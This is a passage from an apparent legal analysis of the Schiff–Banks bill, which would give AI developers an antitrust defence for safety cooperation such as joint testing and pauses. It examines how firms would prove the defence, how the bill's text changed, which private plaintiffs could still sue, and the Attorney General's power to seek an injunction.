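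This provision covers more than the deployment of "high-risk AI models", which is how the sponsors' press release describes it. The bill would also protect an agreement to stop training, and it sets no threshold for how capable or dangerous a model must be and no maximum length for the delay. The developers can start without waiting for the department's reply or approval.

The developers also need not prove that the delay reduced the danger, or that a shorter one would have been inadequate. The bill therefore requires less proof than the patient-care defence in *Wilk*, which required an objectively reasonable concern and no adequate alternative that restricted competition less. But a plaintiff disputing the developers' purpose could still use a poor fit between the danger and the delay as evidence against them. If the biological tests took ten days, the developers would have to explain why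 they held the models back for another twenty.

Developers must notify the department before they undertake the "proposed coordinated delay or limitation". They could therefore apparently negotiate a pause, and even sign the agreement, before giving notice. This would protect much of what Amodei meant by safety conversations, provided that the talks led to a notice. If the talks collapsed and nobody filed one, the developers could argue that they didn't need to because they never undertook a delay, and also that they had merely exchanged information under section 3(a)(1). A court might reject both arguments if the talks had been mainly about release dates. Congress could remove the doubt by expressly protecting failed negotiations.

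### Proving each element

Section 3(c) requires the firm to prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it acted "in good faith and for the exclusive purpose described in subsection (a)". Section 3(c) covers both activities, so a firm that relies on section 3(a)(2) must also prove good faith, even though that provision mentions only purpose.

The bill does not define good faith. Courts would probably require at least an honest belief that the risk was real and that the cooperation would help with it. A developer could prove this with a technical assessment its staff wrote before the agreement, and with testimony from the people who acted on that assessment. Its case would be stronger if safety staff had proposed the delay before anybody in sales knew of it, and weaker if the developer had warned its rivals that a type of model was too dangerous to release while quietly preparing to release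 one.

Good faith and exclusive purpose are different requirements. Suppose a developer sincerely believes that a new model could help terrorists, and also wants a pause because its own competing model is late. Its belief about the danger is honest, but it may lose the defence because it has a second reason for the pause.

Section 3(b) also requires any firm that receives information or assistance to use it for a covered security purpose and to have "implemented reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. The three developers would need these controls badly, because each learns what its rivals' unreleased models can do. Good evidence would include a list of employees with access to the test results, logs of who opened them, and a rule that keeps the results from staff who set prices and launch dates. A policy the firm wrote after the lawsuit began would be weak evidence.

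What counts as reasonable probably depends on the firm. Just Security argues that the bill would help smaller developers, which now have limited ways to cooperate. At a start-up with twelve employees, the same people may do both safety and product work, so the firm cannot separate the two teams. A judge might accept a written promise and restricted access to files from such a firm but expect much more from Google.

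These conditions apply only to recipients. If one developer warns another about a jailbreak, and the recipient's sales staff use the warning to win the sender's customers, the recipient loses its protection. The sender should keep its protection if it acted in good faith and for a security purpose. In a mutual exchange, every firm is a recipient, so each needs controls.

Prior notice should be the easiest element to prove, because the developers can produce a dated copy. The notice must give "the specific covered artificial intelligence security risk and the scope of the proposed restriction", so a letter announcing a pause "for safety reasons" would not be enough. The developers should name the models, the biological danger they are testing for and the thirty-day limit. If they later wanted sixty days, they would be wise to file another notice before the first thirty ran out, because the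 original would not cover the longer restriction.

The burden clause covers only good faith and purpose, but the firm would almost certainly have to prove the covered risk and the notice as well, because both are part of the exemption that section 3(c) makes an affirmative defence.

The firm has a better argument about use and controls, because they are in a separate subsection headed "Limitation". It could argue that the plaintiff is relying on an exception to the exemption and should have to prove that the exception applies. It could also argue that Congress would have included controls in the burden clause if it had wanted the firm to prove them. The plaintiff could answer that subsection (a) "shall not apply" to a recipient "unless" it meets these conditions, so meeting them is part of the firm's defence. The firm also knows far more about its own controls than its customers do. Courts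 would probably side with the plaintiff, though less confidently than on notice.

The answer could decide a case in which a developer had routinely deleted its access logs and nobody could tell whether its sales staff had read a rival's test results.

It is also unclear whether one firm's commercial motive would remove protection from the other firms in an agreement. Section 3(c) refers to "the entity's actions", which suggests that each developer proves its own purpose and doesn't lose protection because of a partner's. But section 3(a)(2) protects agreements "for the exclusive purpose" of reducing risk, and a plaintiff could argue that an agreement fails that test if one of its three members joined to protect a product launch. The mushroom growers lost their exemption because of a single ineligible member. Developers would therefore have reason to ask about each other's motives before signing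 and to record the answers.

### When security and revenue point the same way

The bill defines an exclusive purpose as one with "not more than an insubstantial part of the relevant action being for other purposes". A small commercial element therefore does not defeat the defence. The definition gives no percentage and leaves unclear how to treat an action that has two purposes throughout.

Some actions have parts that a judge can assess separately. For example, a forty-page report about a distillation campaign might include a page on the sender's pricing plans, and the judge can decide whether that page is more than an insubstantial part. The judge cannot divide the blocking of fraudulent accounts this way, because every blocked account makes it harder for a foreign lab both to copy a dangerous capability and to sell a cheap substitute for the developer's product.

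A court could compare the strength of the developer's motives, in which case a strong wish to protect revenue would defeat the defence. Or it could look for any part of the conduct that only the commercial motive explains. Then the developer would keep the defence if it did only what security required, even if it was glad of the extra income.

Tax law supports both. In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), the bureau in Washington, D.C., claimed an exemption from social security taxes for organisations that operated "exclusively" for educational and similar purposes. It warned the public about swindlers, taught consumers to buy wisely and urged merchants to advertise honestly. The Supreme Court denied the exemption because the bureau also aimed to make business more profitable. It held that one substantial non-educational purpose defeats the exemption, regardless of the number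 or importance of an organisation's educational purposes.

This precedent could work against AI developers. The bureau's warnings about swindlers served both the public and its members' businesses, much as joint action against distillation would. If a judge followed the case closely, a developer could prove that security was its main purpose and still lose because protecting revenue was another substantial purpose.

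Later tax law is more helpful. The Treasury's regulation on charities resembles the bill's definition: an organisation fails the test if "more than an insubstantial part of its activities" does not further an exempt purpose. The test depends on what the activities achieve. In *Kentucky Bar Foundation v. Commissioner* (1982), the U.S. Tax Court held that a legal foundation qualified for exemption even though its referral service sent clients to private lawyers, because the lawyers' gain was incidental to the service's public benefit. A developer could similarly argue that its extra revenue is incidental to keeping a dangerous capability away from a hostile state.

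The comparison with tax cases is limited because they usually concern everything an organisation does over several years, while the bill concerns a particular action. A bureau with one commercial programme among ten might count that programme as a small part of its work. But a developer in an antitrust suit has to defend the specific agreement the plaintiff attacks, and cannot offset that agreement's commercial purpose by pointing to unrelated safety projects.

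The developers' best argument is that a commercial motive should not always defeat the defence, because the bill itself includes distillation in the first of its six risks. Every company whose model a foreign lab copies has a commercial reason to stop the copying. If that reason were always enough to defeat the defence, the bill would fail in the case its sponsors talk about most. Judges try not to read a statute in a way that makes part of it useless. The sponsors also expected commercial benefits. In the July press release, Schiff's office described distillation as a threat to American "leadership and investment", and Banks said the bill would help the country keep its "competitive edge".

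But the developers could not rely on this argument for everything they did. Suppose 600 of the 24,000 blocked accounts belong to an American start-up that uses the answers to train a cheaper model with proper safeguards. Although those accounts are only 2.5 per cent of the total, a court might well find this part of the action substantial if the start-up is the developers' most serious low-price rival. It might also treat the joint refusal to serve the start-up as a boycott, which section 3(d) excludes from the protection for exchanges of information.

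A joint delay makes the problem worse. Just Security suggests that American developers could limit new models to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese labs would have to wait longer to distil them. Meserole testified that the American lead over foreign models had once been twelve to eighteen months, and that distillation had helped shrink it to between four and six. Each developer has little reason to restrict access alone if foreign labs can copy a comparable model from a rival, so there is a serious security argument for an agreement. But the agreement would also relieve each developer of pressure to match its rivals' launches, and might let it charge the trusted partners more.

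An agreement's effect on each developer's business would be useful evidence of that developer's purpose. A developer with a finished model gives up sales when it agrees to wait, which suggests that it has a reason other than commercial gain. A developer whose model is three months late gives up nothing and gains time to catch up, so it would find it much harder to prove an exclusive purpose, even if it signed the same agreement with the same sincere concern about distillation.

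The developer must persuade the court that no substantial commercial purpose existed, which is hard to show from the internal files of a for-profit company. If a finance director notes that blocking the accounts will protect $50 million in sales, the note describes an effect, and a judge need not infer that the company acted for that reason. A message proposing that the developers announce the pause "before the March launch" of a rival's product would be far more damaging, because it suggests a commercial purpose.

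Congress could make the defence easier to prove by requiring only a "primary" security purpose, or by stating that a commercial benefit does not by itself disprove an exclusive security purpose. The second change would be safer because it would settle the distillation case without protecting a developer that wanted a pause partly to delay a competitor.

### How the text changed in five weeks

The earliest public version of the Schiff–Banks bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered on 18 June 2026, apparently as an addition to the annual defence bill. On 13 July Schiff and Banks submitted a similar text, Senate amendment 6561, to the Senate's defence bill, S. 4784. The Congressional Record prints the amendment in the pages that open with *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). On 23 July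 they introduced the standalone bill in the Senate, and Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced it in the House.

| Provision | Latta amendment, 18 June | Senate amendment 6561, 13 July | Schiff–Banks bill, 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for delay | Exchanges of information or assistance to coordinate strategies for delay | Same | Coordination and agreements to delay |
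| Who receives the notice | Attorney General and FTC | Attorney General | Head of the antitrust division |
| What must be for an exclusive purpose | The use of the information or assistance | The information or assistance | The relevant action |
| Risk from covered nations | Fifth on the list, without the word "distilled" | Same | First on the list, with "distilled" added |
| AI that improves itself | Must create a "reasonable risk" of another listed harm | Same | Must create a "substantial risk" |
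| Damage to infrastructure | Includes effects on national economic security | Same | Leaves those effects out |

The most important change is that the July bill expressly covers agreements. Both amendments protected firms that exchanged information to coordinate a delay, but they did not mention an agreement to carry it out. Because courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, the developers might have had protection for discussing the thirty-day hold but not for the hold itself.

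The definition of exclusive purpose changed along with it. Under Latta's version, a sender's protection could have depended on how the recipient later used the information, which the sender could not control. Under the July wording, protection depends on the action itself. This suits a joint pause better, since a pause is not information that somebody can use, but it also creates the difficulty with actions that serve two purposes throughout.

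Other changes narrowed the bill. Developers can no longer claim a risk to infrastructure based on a threat to economic security alone, which removes an argument that could have covered ordinary commercial losses. The higher threshold for self-improving AI matters more for a slowdown like the one Anthropic has proposed. Developers would have to connect automated AI research to a substantial risk of another listed harm, such as loss of human control.

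The earlier versions also gave officials more power over the exemption. According to the Congressional Record, Senate amendment 6561 would have denied the exemption if the Attorney General determined that firms were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Latta's version gave the FTC the same power. A developer could have joined a pause with good evidence of its purpose and then lost the exemption because an official disagreed. The July bill drops this language and has separate rules for government injunctions.

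The Senate amendment has a small drafting error. It refers to firms "described in section 3", although the amendment is a single section. The senators probably adapted it for the defence bill from their own earlier standalone bill, which had a section 3.

### Where the bill stands

The Schiff–Banks bill was not law at the start of December 2026. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) science legislation tracker, in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), showed no action on the Senate bill after its introduction as of 29 July. AIP also reports that the House version had nine cosponsors in late July, five Republicans and four Democrats. *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026), on the site wtfvote.us, lists the Senate bill with the Senate Judiciary Committee.

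It is less clear whether the measure ever got into the defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported for Semafor on 17 September that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, but the headline says only that they sought one. The official record supports the headline. The Senate ordered amendment 6561 "to lie on the table", which made it available for later debate but did not adopt it. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, had to compare the bill the House had passed with the Senate committee's text. The full Senate had still not begun its debate at the start of November, so it could not have adopted the amendment by then.

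Perhaps party leaders had promised the senators that they would include the exemption in an agreed package. That would explain the word "secured", but such a promise has no legal effect until Congress passes the text. Latta's filing proves that he offered an amendment in the House, but not that the House adopted it.

In late November, the antitrust measure could still pass as part of the defence bill, because negotiators can add provisions to the final compromise. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle that compromise together with defence spending. The Legal 500 describes the spending total as the most difficult point in dispute. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of both parties also wanted to use the bill to tighten export controls on AI chips. The antitrust measure would compete with such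 proposals for space in the bill and negotiators' time.

If Congress does not enact the measure by 3 January 2027, when the 119th Congress ends, the standalone bill and the amendments will lapse. The sponsors would have to introduce a new bill, which Schiff and Banks could both do because their Senate terms run until January 2031, and the committees would start again. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

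The Schiff–Banks bill takes its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which is due to expire on 11 December. If the act lapses, a plaintiff might argue that the definitions have lapsed too. A court would probably still apply them as Congress wrote them, but the drafters of a new version could avoid the argument by copying the two definitions into the bill.

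Even if Congress passed the bill in December, it would probably not help the defendants in *Buist*. Courts presume that a statute does not change the legal consequences of past conduct unless Congress clearly says so, and the bill has no such provision. Congress would need to apply the bill expressly to pending cases, as it did with the residency match law.

The protection for delay is the part of the bill most likely to meet resistance. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration criticised that request, which goes beyond the Schiff–Banks bill, but section 3(a)(2) of the bill would also permit competitors to slow down together. Congress could enact section 3(a)(1) without section 3(a)(2). The three developers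 would then have the bill's defence for testing each other's models, but not for holding those models back for thirty days.

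## What could private plaintiffs still sue over?

If the Schiff–Banks bill became law, customers and competitors could still sue over safety cooperation, because the bill does not bar claims but gives firms a defence they would have to prove. The Clayton Act limits who can sue over an antitrust violation, however, and some businesses that would lose money from a joint pause probably could not sue.

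### What a private plaintiff must show

Section 4 of the Clayton Act lets any person "injured in his business or property" by an antitrust violation sue for treble damages. That wording excludes physical injury, so a patient harmed by an AI-assisted attack on a hospital could not sue under Section 4. Section 16 lets a person threatened with loss ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the violation.

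Under either section, the plaintiff must show antitrust injury, meaning a loss caused by the harm to competition that makes the conduct unlawful. The requirement comes from *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick, a maker of bowling equipment, had taken over bowling centres that could not pay their debts to it. Rival centres sued for the profits they would have earned if those centres had closed. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the rivals had lost money from continued competition, which the antitrust laws exist to protect.

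Courts also ask how directly the violation harmed the plaintiff, how speculative the damages are, and whether someone closer to the violation could sue instead. Lawyers call the whole inquiry antitrust standing. Standing is usually easier to establish for an injunction, because an injunction carries no risk that two plaintiffs will recover the same money.

A customer can usually recover federal antitrust damages only if it bought directly from one of the firms that broke the law. In *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977), concrete block makers that had allegedly fixed prices sold to masonry contractors, who worked for general contractors, who built for the state. The Supreme Court did not let the state recover the overcharge allegedly passed down to it, because courts would struggle to trace the overcharge and the makers might have to pay for it twice.

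Suppose a software company pays an AI developer for access to a model and builds a legal research service on it. If the developer unlawfully agrees with its rivals to hold back a better model, the software company can seek damages as a direct purchaser. The lawyers who subscribe to the service are indirect purchasers. Under federal law, they could seek an injunction but ordinarily not damages, though many states allow indirect purchasers to seek damages under their own laws.

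### Paying customers

Subscribers who pay a developer directly have the clearest standing. The Supreme Court held in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) that consumers who overpay because of an antitrust violation are injured in their property. A joint pause might leave subscribers paying the same price for a worse product than competition would have provided.

The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar injury in *Glen Holly Entertainment v. Tektronix* (2003). The plaintiff rented out Lightworks film-editing machines made by Tektronix, and sued after Tektronix allegedly agreed with its main competitor to discontinue them. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of antitrust injury, but the appeals court reinstated the claim over that agreement because the plaintiff had lost the choice between two competing products. That precedent would help AI subscribers in California's federal courts, though a thirty-day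 hold is much less drastic than discontinuing a product.

*Buist v. Anthropic* is the only widely reported private antitrust suit so far over AI safety coordination. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). Because they paid for one or more of the four companies' services, the *Illinois Brick* limit on damages claims by indirect purchasers should not be a serious obstacle. They still have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers got less as a result. For an injunction, a threatened loss is enough, but they would still have to show an actual or threatened antitrust violation.

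AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google made illegal AI deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The concession is sensible because the Supreme Court has held that competitors do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly petitioning the government.

An earlier suit by ChatGPT subscribers faced a more difficult standing argument. In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), they claimed that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI was anticompetitive because it restricted OpenAI's supply of computing power, making ChatGPT worse and more expensive. Microsoft replied that the subscribers could not show a direct injury because they had bought their subscriptions from OpenAI (TechRadar, *Microsoft seeks dismissal of antitrust claims involving OpenAI pricing*). The judge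 dismissed the antitrust claim in September 2026 but refused to send the case to arbitration (Dreid, 2026, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

Arbitration could matter more to subscribers than standing, because each would lose so little. Suppose a three-month pause makes a $20-a-month subscription worth 10 per cent less. Each subscriber loses $6, or $18 after trebling, which would not pay for an hour of a lawyer's time. If ten million subscribers sue together, the trebled claim is $180 million. A contract that requires each customer to arbitrate alone can therefore end the dispute in practice.

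The Supreme Court enforced such a contract in *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013). A merchant could have recovered at most $38,549 after trebling, while the economic evidence might have cost more than $1 million. The majority held that the merchants had no right to an affordable way to prove an antitrust claim.

SpaceXAI tried to invoke arbitration in *Buist* and to separate its part of the case. The plaintiffs opposed both efforts in late October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that by 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company from the case.

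An arbitration clause can give a firm some of the benefits of an immunity without legislation. A judge decides whether the clause applies before deciding the merits, and federal law lets the firm appeal immediately if the judge refuses to send the case to arbitration. In *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the trial court must pause the case during such an appeal. The clause protects a firm only against people who have agreed to it, so a competitor that never bought the firm's product could normally still sue in court.

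### Competitors, blocked users and suppliers

A competitor outside a joint pause will often gain from it. If a fourth developer launches a model while three others hold theirs back for thirty days, it has less competition and may be able to charge more. The Supreme Court explained in *Matsushita v. Zenith Radio* (1986) that competitors generally cannot recover damages for a conspiracy to raise prices or restrict output, because such a conspiracy benefits them.

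The competitor has a better claim if the cooperating firms deny it something it needs. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI, start-ups and smaller companies are not members of the Frontier Model Forum. Suppose a start-up loses customers because of an attack that every member of a threat exchange had known about for a month. The start-up could argue that the members kept it out to make its product less secure, and so less competitive.

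A start-up shut out of a threat exchange would probably need detailed evidence about the exchange to support an antitrust claim. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying co-operative had expelled an office-supply shop. The Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule without proof that the co-operative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competition. A threat exchange might meet that test if only its members could see attacks in time to stop them. It probably would not if the start-up could buy similar warnings from a security company.

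A developer would have a stronger case if its rivals persuaded cloud companies not to rent computing power to anyone who refused to join a pause. That would be a group boycott aimed directly at the plaintiff. AI companies have shown they will sue each other under antitrust law. In August 2025, Elon Musk sued Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court, alleging that they had teamed up to thwart competition in AI (Liedtke, 2025, *Musk sues Apple and OpenAI, accusing them of being 'monopolists'*). Musk's AI company is now a defendant in *Buist*.

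Users whom developers have cut off as suspected distillers could also sue. For example, an American start-up might send a model thousands of similar chemistry questions to check its own software. Because these queries look like distillation, three developers might block the start-up on the same afternoon. The start-up would have paid the developers directly and could show a loss to its business.

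Whether the start-up has a good claim depends on how the developers blocked it. If they agreed to refuse it service, it can sue as the target of a boycott. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), the Supreme Court let a small appliance shop sue over an alleged agreement to deny it well-known brands, even though hundreds of nearby shops sold similar goods. But if one developer only sent the others a warning and each made its own decision, there may be no agreement to refuse service. The start-up would then have to challenge the exchange of information itself.

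A lab that had actually distilled the developers' models would have more trouble suing. Developers could argue that it lost only access it had obtained by breaking their terms, and that this loss does not harm lawful competition. A foreign company can bring an American antitrust suit, but one that had used thousands of false accounts would have to answer questions about them under oath and would risk a counterclaim.

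Suppliers might lose the most from a pause and still lack standing. If developers postpone their training runs for six months, a cloud company loses orders, but its loss follows from a restriction on the sale of AI models. A court would probably see the developers' customers as the more direct victims. In *Associated General Contractors v. Carpenters* (1983), the Supreme Court dismissed a union's antitrust claim partly because the union's losses were indirect and other victims had better reason to sue.

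The cloud company could have standing if the developers agreed on how much computing power each would buy, because sellers can sue over agreements that restrict competition between buyers. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), the Supreme Court let farmers sue refiners that had agreed on the price they would pay for sugar beets. An agreement to cap the computing used for training would fall between an agreement on products and an agreement on purchases, since it would restrict both the developers' future products and their demand for chips.

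The publisher Penske Media and the education company Chegg recently tested a broader theory of supplier standing in two suits against Google. They claimed that they supplied the material in Google's search index in return for visitors from search results. Alternatively, they argued that their injuries were "inextricably intertwined" with those of Google's new AI competitors. Judge Amit Mehta held that neither argument gave them standing to challenge Google's alleged monopoly in general search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*. TheWrap's *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* reports that Penske can refile its case.

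A publisher that licenses training data to AI developers would face a similar difficulty if it sued because a pause had reduced their demand. It would have a stronger claim if the developers had agreed among themselves on what to pay for data.

Some opponents of AI firms have avoided these requirements by suing under other laws. In November, four non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in a California state court to stop them from developing or deploying new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the non-profits accuse the companies of competing unfairly by endangering public health and interfering with people's property. The Schiff–Banks bill covers only antitrust law, so it would not affect that claim. A court order to stop would not be an agreement between competitors, but a settlement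 in which all five companies promised each other to pause might be one.

### What the private-action clause preserves

Section 3(d)(2) of the Schiff–Banks bill provides that nothing in it limits private suits over any antitrust violation "that is not exempt under this section". This does little to settle which suits can succeed, because the firm must prove the exemption as a defence in the same suit. The plaintiff keeps the ordinary claim, including treble damages, unless the firm proves that defence, in which case there was no violation to sue over. The two sides might not know the result until after discovery or a trial.

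The answer could come sooner if the developers failed a simple condition. If the bill had been law in September, and the chief executives had made the agreement alleged in *Buist* through their public statements, section 3(a)(2) could not have protected the slowdown unless they had sent the Justice Department a notice before it began. The subscribers could have established the lack of prior notice from dates, without evidence of motive.

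AI firms might argue that Congress had left joint pauses to the Justice Department, since it receives the notices and can ask for an injunction. They could cite *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that the securities laws implicitly barred investors' antitrust claims against banks over the sale of new shares, partly because a federal agency already supervised the conduct. Section 3(d)(2) makes that argument very weak. Private plaintiffs would not have to wait for the department to act, and its silence after a notice would not defeat their claims.

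The clause does not settle what happens when some participants prove the defence and others do not. If the exemption protects each developer separately, subscribers might lose against two of the three and win against the third because its executives wanted to delay a competitor. Because liability is joint and several, that one company could apparently owe three times the subscribers' entire loss, even if the other two had held back larger or more popular models.

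### Why the listed exclusions do not cover delay

Section 3(d)(1) lists conduct that the bill does not permit: price-fixing, dividing a market between competitors, monopolising or trying to monopolise a market, boycotts, and exchanges of price or cost information. In the U.S. Senate text, the list restricts only subsection (a)(1), which protects exchanges of information and assistance. It does not mention subsection (a)(2), which protects agreements to delay or limit AI.

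Plaintiffs challenging an information exchange can use the list to defeat the defence without proving motive. Suppose the three developers compare reports of a new jailbreak and also tell each other what it costs to run their models. Even if they honestly want to calculate how cheaply an attacker could exploit the flaw, the exchange of cost information falls outside the protection. The plaintiff would still have to prove that it violated antitrust law.

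The list leaves out two items from the corresponding clause in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act: customer lists and information about future competitive planning. The drafters may have omitted them to avoid obstructing the bill's purposes, since developers can hardly compare suspicious accounts without discussing customers, and a warning about an unreleased model may reveal plans for it. An exchange of launch dates can still be unlawful, and a plaintiff can use the dates as evidence that the exchange had a commercial purpose.

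The earlier act applies its list to everything it protects. Developers could therefore argue that the Schiff–Banks bill's drafters deliberately exempted agreements to delay from the list. Courts often presume that Congress acts deliberately when it includes words in one provision and omits them from the next. The difference also has a practical reason, since applying the list to delay might take away much of the protection in subsection (a)(2). For example, if developers agree to release a dangerous model only to vetted laboratories for three months, a company they turn away could call this a boycott.

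A plaintiff could answer that subsection (a)(2) needs no list of exclusions because it never covered such conduct. The subsection protects agreements that reduce risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting" AI, and that wording doesn't mention prices. If the three developers also agree to charge $50 a month during the pause, they have fixed a price. They might claim that a high price limits dangerous use, but a court that reads antitrust exemptions narrowly would probably reject this.

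The plaintiff's argument is less convincing for market division, because developers can divide a market by limiting where each deploys a model. Suppose three developers agree that one will offer its biology model only to universities, another only to drug companies, and the third only to government laboratories. They say each can monitor its users more closely if it specialises. Each has limited the deployment of AI, as subsection (a)(2) allows, but each group of customers now has only one supplier.

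The exclusive-purpose test closes part of this gap. According to the Just Security article, coordination beyond good-faith efforts to address covered risks would get no protection. Developers will lose the defence if messages show that they chose their customers by expected revenue. They may keep it if they prove that better monitoring was their only substantial purpose, even if prices rise and an independent monitor would have worked just as well. The test depends on why they acted and does not require a judge to weigh the benefit against the harm to customers.

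A judge would probably not protect price-fixing but might protect a sincere division of customers or a sincere boycott. The difference between the two subsections would also affect how developers deal with suspected distillers. A joint refusal to serve them may count as a boycott, so the developers would be safer if they first sent the Justice Department a notice describing the refusal as an agreement to limit the use of their models. A blocked start-up could argue that subsection (a)(2) covers limits on AI systems, not on particular customers, but the developers could reasonably point to the word "use" in response.

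Congress could prevent much of this dispute by applying the exclusions for price-fixing and exchanges of price information to both subsections. For boycotts and market division, it could protect only restrictions that the developers describe in their notice and that are necessary to reduce the stated risk. The bill currently has no necessity test.

### Can plaintiffs obtain the notice?

A notice of a joint delay would help a plaintiff prove that the firms had an agreement, which is often the hardest part of a section 1 case. It would also put on record the danger the firms claimed and the restriction they proposed. If the notice described a thirty-day hold on one model and the firms held back three models for sixty days, the plaintiff could show that much of the delay fell outside the notice.

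Section 3(e) of the bill exempts notices from the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist or rival could not obtain one through a public-records request under that act. But the exemption does not by itself make the notices privileged in litigation. Under federal discovery rules, a party can demand relevant documents that are not privileged, provided the request is proportionate to the needs of the case.

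Section 3(e) also requires that information submitted to the department be "used solely for the purpose of section 4", which means the bill's own section on injunctions by the Attorney General, not section 4 of the Clayton Act. So the firms could argue that nobody may use the notice in a private suit for damages.

Two Supreme Court cases about census records suggest that whether a plaintiff can obtain a record might depend on whose copy they want. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Court protected the Census Bureau's address lists from discovery because the Census Act strictly limited how the bureau could use and disclose them. But in *St. Regis Paper v. United States* (1961), the Court ordered a company to give the FTC the company's own copies of census reports, because the confidentiality rules at that time restricted only the government. Congress changed the law in 1962 to protect companies'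 copies as well.

The Schiff–Banks bill does not expressly protect a firm's own copy of a notice, so the firm would have a weaker argument for refusing to hand it over than the Justice Department, whose argument would be fairly strong. The firm could argue that the restriction covers "any information submitted", wherever a copy is kept. But if that kept the notice out of private suits altogether, the firm could not use it to prove its own defence under subsection (a)(2). A judge is unlikely to let the firm rely on the notice while hiding it from the other side.

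The judge could still protect technical secrets by letting only the plaintiff's outside lawyers and experts see the notice, and by ordering the parties to remove details of a dangerous capability from public filings. These protections would matter especially if the plaintiff were a competing developer.

Unlike the public notices under the NCRPA, a confidential notice could prevent some suits from being filed. If three developers agree to postpone their models and notify only the government, subscribers may think that each was late independently. Private plaintiffs ordinarily have four years to sue for damages. Courts can extend that period when defendants fraudulently conceal a violation, but developers could argue that giving the government the confidential notice the law required was not improper concealment.

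## What could the Attorney General, the FTC and the states still do?

If the Schiff–Banks bill became law, federal and state enforcers could still bring antitrust cases over safety cooperation, and firms could raise the bill's defence against all of them. Only the Attorney General, however, could stop a joint pause that developers had sincerely adopted for safety by proving that it would probably make AI more dangerous. No public enforcer appears to have brought an antitrust case over the alleged slowdown; private subscribers filed *Buist*.

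### When a sincere pause makes AI more dangerous

Section 4 of the U.S. Senate bill lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction against "an action that violates the antitrust laws". By itself this adds little, because the Sherman Act has let the department seek such injunctions since 1890. The new part is section 4(b), which removes the exemption in the Attorney General's suit if either:

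- the firms fail to prove good faith and an exclusive purpose; or
- the Attorney General "demonstrates" that their conduct is reasonably likely to increase covered AI security risks overall.

Firms already have to prove good faith and purpose to use the defence, so the only new argument the department gains is that a well-meant plan will increase risk. Subscribers and competitors cannot use that argument to defeat the defence, though they can still attack the firms' motives.

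Suppose the three developers make a second agreement, separate from their thirty-day testing hold. For six months, none of them will release a model that is very good at finding software flaws, because they fear criminals will use it. The department replies that hospitals and power companies need such models to repair their systems before a Chinese lab releases something similar. If the department is right, the delay makes successful attacks on critical infrastructure more likely, even though the developers wanted to prevent them.

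A judge would struggle to decide whether risk had increased "overall". The pause might, for example, lower the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic from 2 per cent to 1 per cent but raise the chance of a serious attack on the power grid from 3 per cent to 5 per cent. The sum of the two chances would rise from 5 per cent to 6 per cent. But if the pandemic would kill a million people and the grid attack a thousand, the pause would prevent 10,000 expected deaths and add 20. The bill defines a covered risk as a "potential" for certain outcomes, and has no rule on whether to compare probabilities or expected deaths.

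The department's burden may be lighter than it looks. It has to show only that an increase is "reasonably likely", which might mean a chance below 50%. Judges also tend to respect the executive branch's assessments of national security, and the department could support its case with intelligence reports about foreign labs.

Higher prices and slower innovation are not covered risks. If a pause reduces the danger slightly but costs customers billions of dollars, section 4(b) gives the department no extra argument against it.

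### How can exempt conduct violate the antitrust laws?

Read literally, section 4 seems to leave the Attorney General unable to stop a pause once the developers have proved their defence, however dangerous the pause is. The Attorney General can stop only conduct that violates the antitrust laws, and under section 3 protected conduct "shall not be considered a violation".

The likely answer is that section 4(b) tells the judge to disregard the exemption when deciding whether to grant an injunction. The case would then proceed like this:

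1. The department proves that the developers' agreement unreasonably restrains trade.
2. The developers prove that they meet the conditions of the exemption.
3. The department proves that the agreement is reasonably likely to increase AI risks overall.
4. The judge sets the exemption aside, treats the agreement as an ordinary antitrust violation and decides whether to forbid it.

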